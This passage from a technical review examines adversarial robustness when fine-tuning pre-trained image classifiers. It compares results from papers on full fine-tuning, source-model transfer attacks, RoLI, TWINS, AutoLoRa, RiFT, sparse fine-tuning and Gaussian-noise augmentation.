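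In the widest network, a budget of only 0.01 raised linear-probing accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.45% to 50.72% on Birdsnap. In the other three networks, the same budget changed accuracy on these datasets by at most 2.5 points. The widest network's gains are hard to attribute to robustness, because such a small budget can hardly make a network robust. The standard version of this network may have scored lower partly because of some unnoticed difference in how it was trained.

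The results also conflict with those of Shafahi and colleagues, whose standard ImageNet model had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR than their robust one. Utrera and colleagues attribute this to the ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 in the earlier study. But Salman and colleagues also tested ℓ∞ models, and with linear probing on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 reached 93.35% accuracy, compared with 78.16% for a standard one.

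The standard baselines probably explain more. Shafahi and colleagues got 90.49% on CIFAR-10 from a standard ResNet-50 with a new last layer, about 11 points more than Salman and colleagues did. Against the higher baseline, the best robust ResNet-50 would lead by four points instead of 15.

### What full fine-tuning keeps

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, measured robustness, which Salman and colleagues had left out. They trained all the weights of a ResNet-18 on clean images, starting from random weights, a standard ImageNet model or a robust one. They attacked the trained models with ten-step PGD and a budget of 0.5, which evidently means half a colour level. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

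| Dataset | Random start | Standard start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 89.8% / 15.7% | 86.0% / 75.4% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% | 92.0% / 27.9% | 86.2% / 78.0% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 81.3% / 18.6% | 61.9% / 45.5% |
| Food | 74.5% / 28.2% | 78.9% / 22.3% | 70.5% / 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 95.5% / 1.3% | 95.8% / 66.1% |

Networks that started from robust pre-trained weights were far more robust after full fine-tuning than those that started from standard weights on every dataset, so fine-tuning had not erased all of the robustness. But the attack budget here was 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the 8/255 at which Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.61% robust accuracy. On Cars, starting from robust weights gave lower accuracy and robustness than starting from random weights.

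The table also suggests that standard pre-training makes a network more fragile than training from scratch, but this is less certain under AutoAttack. Training from scratch gave higher robust accuracy than starting from the standard model on Pets (5.6% versus 1.0%) and CIFAR-10 (18.6% versus 0.4%), but lower on Flowers (3.5% versus 11.4%). The standard model also did much worse on a simple dataset of printed letters.

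Better evidence of inheritance comes from universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images. The patterns that Zhang, Sang and colleagues computed on the pre-trained model also fooled the fine-tuned models but barely affected models trained from scratch, so some fragile features must have passed from the source to the new model. Fine-tuned models were also generally more fragile the more their task differed from ImageNet. Larger networks were less fragile. Across seven datasets, average robust accuracy rose from 16.7% for ResNet-18 to 29.6% for a residual network 11 times its size.

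### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a standard ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and tested it with 15-step PGD at 1/255, every 50 updates at first and less often later. On Caltech-256, most fine-tuning methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end.

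Some of the early rise in robustness is automatic, because a model that cannot yet classify clean images cannot classify attacked ones either. The later fall is a real trade-off with clean accuracy. On Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, robustness fell sharply while clean accuracy gained its last ten points or so, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two. Stopping early could therefore preserve some robustness to very small attacks.

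Li and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods. Among them, BitFit changes only the constants added within each layer, Compacter inserts small trainable modules, and LoRA adds compact corrections to the attention weights. For each method, they kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean and robust accuracy, then measured the area under the resulting curve, which would be 1 for a perfect model.

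| Update method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. Yet BitFit was never more than 0.01 behind the best method, so the evidence for preferring Compacter on complex tasks is weak. The models ranked were also all fragile, and the rankings may not hold under adversarial fine-tuning.

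Li and colleagues support their results with a version of a task from Tsipras and colleagues. Their classifier gives d weak features equal weight, and fine-tuning doubles k of the weights. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires a feature strength η of at least 2.33/√(k + d), and they conclude that changing more weights would let the network rely on weaker, more fragile features. But when k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which cannot change a linear classifier's predictions. The calculation counts each feature twice as if the copies were independent, so it does not support their conclusion.

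They also suggest that pre-trained features are relatively robust and that the new task's data introduce the fragile ones. But Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that linear probing on a standard source model, which keeps the features fixed, gave 3.4% robust accuracy on Pets, compared with 15.7% after full fine-tuning. Many fragile features were therefore present before fine-tuning, though training for too long may add more.

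### Attacks through the shared source

An attacker who knows which public model a company started from can exploit the fragility its fine-tuned model inherits, even without access to the fine-tuned model. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested an attack that uses only the public weights to alter an image until one feature in the source model's second-to-last layer becomes very large and the others approach zero. If the fine-tuned model still computes similar features, it will probably misclassify the image too.

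The table gives clean accuracy, then the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors. All the models are ResNet-18s.

| Training method | Dogs | Birds | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 84.2% / 96.1% | 67.0% / 96.5% | 72.5% / 89.0% | 88.5% / 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.8% / 89.4% | 77.7% / 50.3% | 75.4% / 54.8% | 95.7% / 14.1% |
| Fine-tuning with distillation | 84.4% / 95.7% | 78.8% / 58.8% | 78.4% / 79.7% | 95.9% / 43.7% |
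| Training from scratch | 70.8% / 6.0% | 69.8% / 6.1% | 59.9% / 6.7% | 87.4% / 3.0% |
| Renofeation | 78.1% / 9.8% | 79.0% / 3.4% | 76.8% / 11.1% | 95.6% / 2.9% |

The attack succeeded more often on models that stayed closer to their source. Distillation made fine-tuned models more vulnerable here because the source was a standard model, whereas it had preserved robustness for Shafahi and colleagues because their source was robust.

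Renofeation, Chin and colleagues' defence, trains a new model from random weights to match the source model's features. During training, it randomly drops some features and averages the weights from many checkpoints to discourage exact copying. It kept most of the clean accuracy of fine-tuning, though it lost six points on Dogs compared with distillation from pre-trained weights. It protects only against attacks built using the source model, not against an attacker who has the new model's weights.

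The attacks in these tests could change each pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102 colour levels, which anyone would notice. The results therefore show that weaknesses pass from a pre-trained network to its fine-tuned copy, but not how often an invisible attack would succeed.

More recent attacks aim at the large vision models that many applications now share. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) alter an image to disrupt a public model's features as much as possible, then measure the damage in tasks such as classification, segmentation and depth estimation. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets the attention layers and final features of CLIP and other vision transformers. Its attack requires no knowledge of the task, and the same altered image can disrupt several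 applications built on one model.

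## Which layers, loss and architecture give the best result?

For small datasets, the best combination found so far is the standard ConvNeXt-B with full TRADES fine-tuning, reported in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. That benchmark compared 40 pre-trained models, two losses and three ways of updating the weights. The researchers trained all 240 combinations on six datasets and tested each trained model under five conditions, giving 7,200 measurements.

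The datasets show aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite views of land, with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each. All training attacks used the ℓ∞ norm at 4/255. The tests used clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. The benchmark's sum score adds a model's 30 accuracies, one for each pairing of dataset and test condition. All benchmark figures below are this sum divided by 30, which gives the model's average accuracy.

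### Which layers to update

| Update method | Best average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, 50 epochs | 66.0% | ConvNeXt-B, standard pre-training |
| Last layer only, 50 epochs | 30.4% | DeiT-S, robust pre-training |
| All layers, 5 epochs | 25.8% | ConvNeXt-T, robust pre-training |

Updating all layers for 50 epochs gave more than twice the accuracy of either cheaper method. (The paper's text calls this 61% and 53% higher, but those are the percentages by which the cheaper methods fall short.)

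Part of the gap comes from how few updates the lower-compute methods had. Each update used 1,042 images, more than the whole flowers training set, so five epochs meant about five updates on flowers and 35 on cars. Linear probing probably also stopped too early. A robust ConvNeXt-B averaged only 11% with linear probing, whereas the robust models of Salman and colleagues reached 92% clean accuracy on flowers and pets with the same method. Both methods would probably do better with smaller batches or more epochs.

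### TRADES or plain adversarial training?

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES gave a higher average than plain adversarial training for 34 of the 40 models. The mean over all 40 was 42% with TRADES and 34% without. One of the largest differences was for CoaT-Tiny, a hybrid of convolution and attention with fewer than ten million weights, which reached 53% with TRADES and 20% without. A robust ResNet-50 was among the six exceptions, with 33% with TRADES and 39% without.

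The clean-image loss in TRADES may help a model learn the new task before attacks dominate training, much as a gradually rising budget does. The benchmark did not test this explanation. It set β to 1, which puts little weight on robustness, and its rankings combine clean and robust accuracy. Some of TRADES's advantage may therefore come from higher accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends fine-tuning a robust model with a different loss from the one used to pre-train it. On five of the six datasets, the best result from a robust model used a different loss. But all five robust models were pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which also worked better for most standard models.

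### Convolution or attention?

A convolutional network came first on every dataset. The table shows average accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES, for three networks of similar size. The benchmark refers to ImageNet-21k as ImageNet-22k.

| Pre-training | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | not tested | 41.7% |
| ImageNet-21k | 66.0% | not tested | 30.7% |
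| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 56.7% | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Two billion captioned images (CLIP) | 64.7% | not tested | 42.8% |

ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by at least 13 points with every kind of pre-training. But Swin-B, which uses attention, beat ConvNeXt-B in the only row that has both. Older convolutional networks did poorly, with a standard ResNet-50 reaching 30% and EfficientNet-B0 13%. The evidence therefore favours ConvNeXt more than convolutional networks in general.

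ViT-B's large deficit may also be specific to small datasets. When Singh and colleagues trained both networks adversarially on ImageNet, ViT-B was less than two points behind ConvNeXt-B in robust accuracy. The benchmark allowed 140 minutes of tuning for each combination, which may not have been enough to find good settings for every model.

The choice of pre-training data mattered about as much as the architecture. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset gained ConvNeXt-B 11 points, but further standard training on ImageNet-1k removed most of that gain. ViT-B lost 11 points when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. This adds to the conflicting results on whether more standard pre-training data improves robustness.

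### Standard or robust pre-training?

According to the benchmark, standard pre-training on large datasets is best with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, and robust pre-training is best when compute is limited, but both conclusions need qualification. The next table compares standard and robust versions of the same networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Each cell gives the average for the standard model, then the robust one, using whichever loss worked better.

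| Network | All layers, 50 epochs | All layers, 5 epochs | Last layer, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% / 55.4% | 21.4% / 11.2% | 18.7% / 11.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% / 49.0% | 18.4% / 25.8% | 14.6% / 25.2% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% / 30.9% | 13.9% / 9.5% | 14.5% / 5.8% |
| DeiT-S | 28.0% / 44.0% | 18.0% / 12.7% | 9.9% / 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% / 39.3% | 10.9% / 22.0% | 11.6% / 20.6% |

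With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the robust ConvNeXt-B ranked ninth in the benchmark. All eight combinations above it used models pre-trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. The robust ConvNeXt-B did slightly better than a standard ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on the same images. The benchmark included no robust model pre-trained on a larger dataset, so it can't show which type would do better if both had that much data.

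These averages also understate the main benefit of starting from a robust pre-trained network, because they combine results on clean images, corruptions and three kinds of attack. In the aircraft experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues, that benefit was higher robust accuracy.

The claim about limited compute is based on a Borda ranking, which orders the 80 combinations of model and loss on each of the 30 tests and awards points by position. Robust models took the top eight places with linear probing and the top four with five epochs of full fine-tuning. But the robust version had higher average accuracy for only three of the five networks with linear probing, and for two of the five with five epochs of full fine-tuning.

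Such rankings become unreliable when most accuracies are close to zero. A classifier that gives every image the same label ranks higher under attack than a network that recognises many clean images but gets every attacked one wrong. With linear probing and TRADES, EfficientNet-B0 came tenth out of 80 with an average accuracy of 1.8%, which is what guessing would give on these six datasets.

The benchmark covers only small datasets, models with up to about 90 million weights, and training at 4/255. The ranking could change for larger models or stronger attacks. The benchmark also omits ordinary fine-tuning, so it does not measure how much clean accuracy each combination loses in exchange for robustness.

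### Four methods for raising both accuracies

Other researchers have changed the training procedure to reduce the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. RoLI, by Hua and colleagues, trains the last layer before the rest of the network. TWINS, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, keeps using some of the pre-trained model's statistics during fine-tuning. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) sends clean images through a small added branch. RiFT, from *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), retrains only the layer that matters least for robustness.

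The table gives the average change in percentage points. The tests of the first three methods used a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Starting model | Baseline | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoLI | Robust Swin | Adversarial fine-tuning with a random last layer | +7.7 | +6.2 (PGD) |
| TWINS | Robust ResNet-50 | Plain adversarial fine-tuning | +2.2 | +1.2 (AutoAttack) |
| AutoLoRa | Robust ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning with a TRADES loss | +2.0 | +1.7 (AutoAttack) |
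| RiFT | Model adversarially trained on the task itself | The same model before RiFT | about +1.5 | about 0 |

Every baseline here is already adversarially trained, so the gains recover part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They do not show that a robust model can match an ordinary one.

### RoLI: training the last layer first

The first gradients from a random last layer are a poor guide to how the backbone should change. Full fine-tuning can then damage robust features before the last layer has learned anything. RoLI avoids this with two rounds:

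1. Keep the robust backbone fixed and train the last layer on attacked images.
2. Start from that last layer and adversarially fine-tune the whole network.

Here are the results for full fine-tuning of a Swin transformer, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Dataset | Random last layer, clean | Random last layer, robust | RoLI, clean | RoLI, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 59.1% | 94.2% | 60.9% |
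| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 35.6% | 76.3% | 37.4% |
| Caltech | 77.4% | 49.1% | 83.8% | 55.4% |
| CUB | 70.8% | 31.6% | 74.3% | 32.0% |
| Dogs | 65.9% | 24.8% | 91.6% | 45.6% |

Much of RoLI's average gain comes from Stanford Dogs, which is a special case because its photographs come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained model could already distinguish the breeds. On Dogs, linear probing alone reached 91.6% clean and 45.5% robust accuracy, and the second round of RoLI added almost nothing. Without Dogs, RoLI's average gains are 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 points in robust accuracy.

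The first round does not have to use attacks. When Hua and colleagues trained the last layer on clean images in that round, the final Caltech model had 83.2% clean and 52.9% robust accuracy. This kept most of the gain in clean accuracy and more than half of the gain in robust accuracy, with much less computation.

They also found a way to predict when training only the last layer is enough, and it takes little compute. Across 51 models on five datasets, the performance of linear probing relative to full fine-tuning on clean images had a correlation of 0.90 with its relative performance on attacked images. If linear probing matches full fine-tuning in ordinary training on a task, adversarial linear probing will probably do at least as well as adversarial full fine-tuning that starts from a random last layer.

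### TWINS: two sets of normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation rescales each feature inside a network by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the current batch of images. The network also stores running averages of these statistics for later use. During ordinary fine-tuning, statistics from the new task replace those from pre-training. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the old statistics carry information about robustness, and TWINS keeps both sets:

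1. Make two copies of the robust model that share all their weights but not their normalisation statistics.
2. Attack a batch of images using the adaptive copy, which computes its statistics from the current batch.
3. Send half of the attacked images through the adaptive copy and half through the frozen copy, which uses the statistics from pre-training.
4. Add the two losses, with a weight on the second, and update the shared weights.
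5. After training, keep only the adaptive copy.

TWINS had higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial fine-tuning on all five datasets. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.4 to 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Dogs, but 0.2 points lower on Caltech and 0.5 points lower on CUB. When both methods used TRADES, the average gains were smaller, at 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 points in robust accuracy.

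Liu, Xu and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the frozen statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both accuracies fell, so the pre-trained values matter. But this version still beat plain adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets, which suggests a second effect. With ordinary batch normalisation, doubling a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged and halves its gradient. This no longer holds when the statistics are fixed, and the team measured larger and steadier gradients with TWINS.

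Steadier training also reduced the late decline in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, plain adversarial fine-tuning lost 2.9 points between its best and final epochs, while TWINS lost 0.5. Early stopping would give part of this benefit. Averaged over the five datasets, the advantage of TWINS under PGD was 1.8 points at the end of training but 0.6 when each method stopped at its best epoch.

They first tried two simpler ways to preserve robustness. One penalised changes in the features of attacked images, and the other kept training on images from the pre-training set. Neither improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy.

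TWINS suits networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt and most vision transformers instead use layer normalisation, which stores no averages from training. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest extending the method to these networks but did not test this.

### AutoLoRa: a separate path for clean images

When one backbone learns from clean and attacked images together, the two losses may change its weights in different directions. Xu and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients and found it was often close to perpendicular. AutoLoRa therefore trains a separate set of weights on the clean loss.

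The added branch uses LoRA, which represents a correction to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, while a rank-8 correction to it needs a 512 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 512 matrix, with 8,192 entries in total. In AutoLoRa, the branch adds less than 5% to the number of weights.

Let f be the network without the branch, f_b the network with it, x a clean image and x′ its attacked version. The loss for one image is

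$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_b(x),y)+(1-\lambda_1)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x'),y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),\,f_b(x)\big)$$

The first loss term trains the branch and the last layer on clean images without updating the backbone. The second trains the backbone on attacked images. The third trains the backbone to make predictions on attacked images that resemble the branch's predictions on clean ones, which transfers knowledge of clean images to the backbone. After training, the engineer discards the branch, so it doesn't slow the final model.

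The weights λ₁ and λ₂ need no tuning because they are computed from a, the fraction of clean training images that the branch classifies correctly. λ₁ is 1 − a and λ₂ is 6a. At a = 0.01, the attacked images have almost no influence, and the backbone hardly changes while the last layer learns. At a = 0.9, λ₁ is only 0.1 and λ₂ is 5.4. AutoLoRa therefore begins much like RoLI. This may explain some of its benefit, but no experiment has separated this effect from that of the branch.

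Xu and colleagues tested AutoLoRa on robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models across six datasets. It raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in all 12 cases and clean accuracy in 11, compared with fine-tuning under a TRADES loss. The exception was ResNet-50 on Dogs, where clean accuracy fell from 62.68% to 62.33% (their table lists this as a gain).

The comparison with TWINS looks more like the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With ResNet-18, AutoLoRa had higher robust accuracy on all six datasets, by an average of 1.2 points, but lower clean accuracy on all six, by an average of 0.7 points. For every method, the reported checkpoint was the one with the best accuracy on attacked test images. This makes all the results somewhat better than they would be on new images, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

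TWINS and AutoLoRa are designed to start from a robust model, but they can also help without one. When a standard ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a TRADES loss gave only 30.6% clean accuracy and 13.3% robust accuracy under PGD. TWINS reached 57.2% and 26.2%, and AutoLoRa 56.4% and 27.2%. On a small texture dataset, however, all three methods stayed below 27% clean and 10% robust accuracy from a standard start. With a robust start, AutoLoRa reached 48.7% and 27.3% on that dataset.

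### RiFT: retraining the least critical layer

RiFT begins after adversarial training on the task has finished. It assumes that some layers contribute little to robustness and can learn from clean images without harm. For each layer i, Zhu and colleagues measure how much the loss under attack can rise when only that layer's weights θᵢ change, by at most 10% of their length:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|}R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta)$$

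Here R is the average loss on attacked images. The method then has three steps:

1. Calculate this score for every layer and pick the lowest.
2. Fine-tune that layer on clean images and keep all the others fixed.
3. Mix the old and new weights, θ_α = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new, and choose the α that raises clean accuracy most without reducing robustness.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was in the second of the network's four stages. Early in the mixing step, clean accuracy rose, and so did robust accuracy, by about 0.3 points. Fine-tuning the most critical layer, in the last stage, gave the worst trade-off. Across three networks and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by about 1.5 points while robust accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

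A short theorem supports the choice of layer. If fine-tuning stays within the 10% limit, the loss under attack can't rise by more than the layer's score, because the score is the largest rise that any such change could cause. The guarantee is weaker in practice because Zhu and colleagues save time by attacking the images once, without updating the attacks as the weights change, so the computed score may be too low. The final model still needs to be tested with fresh attacks.

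RiFT could also follow adversarial fine-tuning of a pre-trained model, since it needs only a robust network and clean images. Its experiments started from models trained directly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the size of the gain after large-scale pre-training is unknown.

### Changing only a few weights

When fine-tuning starts from a robust network, whether a parameter-efficient method beats full fine-tuning can depend on the dataset and on how the last layer is initialized. Hua and colleagues tested a Swin transformer with a random last layer on five datasets. Changing only the constants added within each layer gave an average of 79.1% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy, compared with 76.3% and 40.0% for full fine-tuning. The Dogs dataset accounts for this advantage. On the other four, robust accuracy was equal and full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate on clean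 images. After RoLI's first round, full fine-tuning had the best average on both measures.

These methods usually give much lower robust accuracy when they start from a standard pre-trained network. Wang, Ding and Wang designed their sparse fine-tuning, which updates only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, to narrow that gap. The table compares it with LoRA and full adversarial fine-tuning at a perturbation size of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

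| Dataset and network | All weights | LoRA | Sparse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 85.0% / 41.2% | 79.5% / 38.6% | 82.6% / 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 83.1% / 40.5% | 75.6% / 35.0% | 78.1% / 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-B | 72.0% / 35.9% | 67.3% / 29.9% | 67.4% / 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 64.1% / 22.6% | 60.8% / 19.8% | 62.6% / 21.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ViT-B | 58.8% / 14.9% | 55.5% / 4.9% | 54.4% / 14.3% |

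Sparse fine-tuning was more robust than LoRA in every row. It was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning in one row and less robust in the other four, and it always had lower clean accuracy than full fine-tuning. Without adversarial training, the same ViT-B had 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly 14 points higher than with sparse fine-tuning, but 0% accuracy under attack.

Updating very few weights seems to be enough. On CIFAR-10, updating only 1% of them gave 81.5% clean and 40.8% robust accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang also tried updating a random 5%, which gave 52.3% clean accuracy and 11.9% under PGD. They conclude that the weights chosen by their method have a special role in robustness. However, all the selections used the same learning rate. Weights with small gradients move less at a given rate, so a higher rate might have improved the results for the random selection.

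Peak memory fell from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes for ViT-B, but each update took as long as in full fine-tuning because the computer still calculates every gradient. LoRA used 6.1 gigabytes and was 46% slower than full fine-tuning.

Other recent work applies LoRA to models that connect images with text. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines it with adversarial training for CLIP when each class has only a few labelled images, and reports better robustness to FGSM and PGD than ordinary LoRA. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) changes the strength of the training attacks over time. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) adds LoRA only to the final projection layer, which leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged for other uses.

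## Can random noise replace adversarial examples?

Random noise can replace adversarial examples for withstanding common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on noisy images makes it clearly more accurate on corrupted images and barely lowers its clean accuracy, but protects it only weakly against attacks. Noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee against small attacks, but the classifier then has to label thousands of noisy copies of each image and return the most common label, and its clean accuracy falls.

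### Large noise and small attacks

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. Clipping the noisy values to that range reduces this to about 135. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 changes the image by at most (4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1. The clipped noise is more than 20 times as large and ruins the picture, while the attack is hard to see.

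Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain how a network can survive the noise and still fail under the attack. Suppose the decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with spread σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of noisy copies lands on the wrong side, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

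$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped random number is below z. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. Noise of this strength has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can therefore fool a network that is right on 99% of noisy copies with a change 24 times shorter than the noise.

Training on noise pushes the boundary away only slowly. In this example, moving it from 0.23 to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Real networks are far from that error rate. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise.

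Ford and colleagues measured distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that were mostly close to the values this formula gives, even though the boundaries of real networks are not flat. For example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found it at 0.189.

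### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet. Their loss on the noisy images is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

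This loss averages over δ instead of maximizing over it as adversarial training does, so one random draw per image is enough. Half of each batch had noise added and the other half stayed clean, to protect clean accuracy. Fine-tuning started at a learning rate of 0.001, the last rate used in the original training, and ran for 30 to 90 epochs.

They tested the models on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths. Three of the corruptions are types of noise, so the table also gives the average over the other 12. AugMix, included for comparison, trains on blends of several ordinary image operations.

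| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Noise fine-tuning, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Noise fine-tuning, five values of σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Adversarial fine-tuning rarely matches the ordinary pre-trained model's accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning with random noise lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised accuracy by 4.8 points on corruptions unlike those used in training. The noise level σ mattered a lot, and about 0.5 worked best. But AugMix had higher accuracy on both clean images and the 12 other corruptions, so noise isn't the best augmentation for this purpose.

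The gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It stayed at 39% on reduced contrast and fell from 46% to 44% in fog.

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 29.1%. Much of this drop follows from the robust network's lower clean accuracy of about 60%, since the robust and ordinary networks each kept roughly half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. But lower clean accuracy cannot explain the gap on fog images, where the robust network scored 5.8% and the ordinary one 45.8%.

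### How much does the pre-trained start contribute?

Ford and colleagues had earlier trained an Inception v3, an older convolutional network, from random weights on noisy ImageNet images, with weaker gains. Rusak and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning a pre-trained Inception v3. The values in the corruption columns below are averages of the accuracies that Rusak and colleagues list for each corruption.

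| Model | Clean accuracy | Three kinds of noise | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, ordinary | 75.9% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Ford and colleagues, noise training from scratch | 74.2% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ordinary | 77.2% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Rusak and colleagues, noise fine-tuning, σ = 0.4 | 78.1% | 59.9% | 46.9% |

On the 12 other corruptions, the two methods gained similar amounts, 4.0 and 4.9 points. Nearly all of fine-tuning's advantage is on noise, and file compression accounts for part of that advantage. The public ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and JPEG compression subtly changes the noise. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise directly in memory, their model was 67.5% accurate, compared with 40.3% on the compressed files. It is unclear why the fine-tuned model was so much more accurate than theirs on compressed noise.

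The methods differed in more than their starting weights. Ford and colleagues added noise to every image and drew σ at random between 0 and 0.4, whereas Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean and used one value of σ. Learning rates and batch sizes differed too, and the fine-tuned model had more training in total.

Rusak and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained ResNet-50 with noise for 120 epochs, starting from random weights, and report that it did worse than fine-tuning, but they give no figures.

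The fine-tuned Inception v3 was also 0.9 points more accurate on clean images than the pre-trained version. This is a rare case in which clean accuracy and resistance to corruptions both rose. Further fine-tuning on clean images might have raised clean accuracy just as much, but Rusak and colleagues did not test this.

### Learning the most harmful noise

Rusak and colleagues also looked for noise that is harder for the classifier than Gaussian noise. They trained a small second network, the noise generator, to turn Gaussian random numbers into random numbers with a different distribution. It treats every pixel separately and does not use the image, so it cannot exploit the weak points of a particular image as PGD can.

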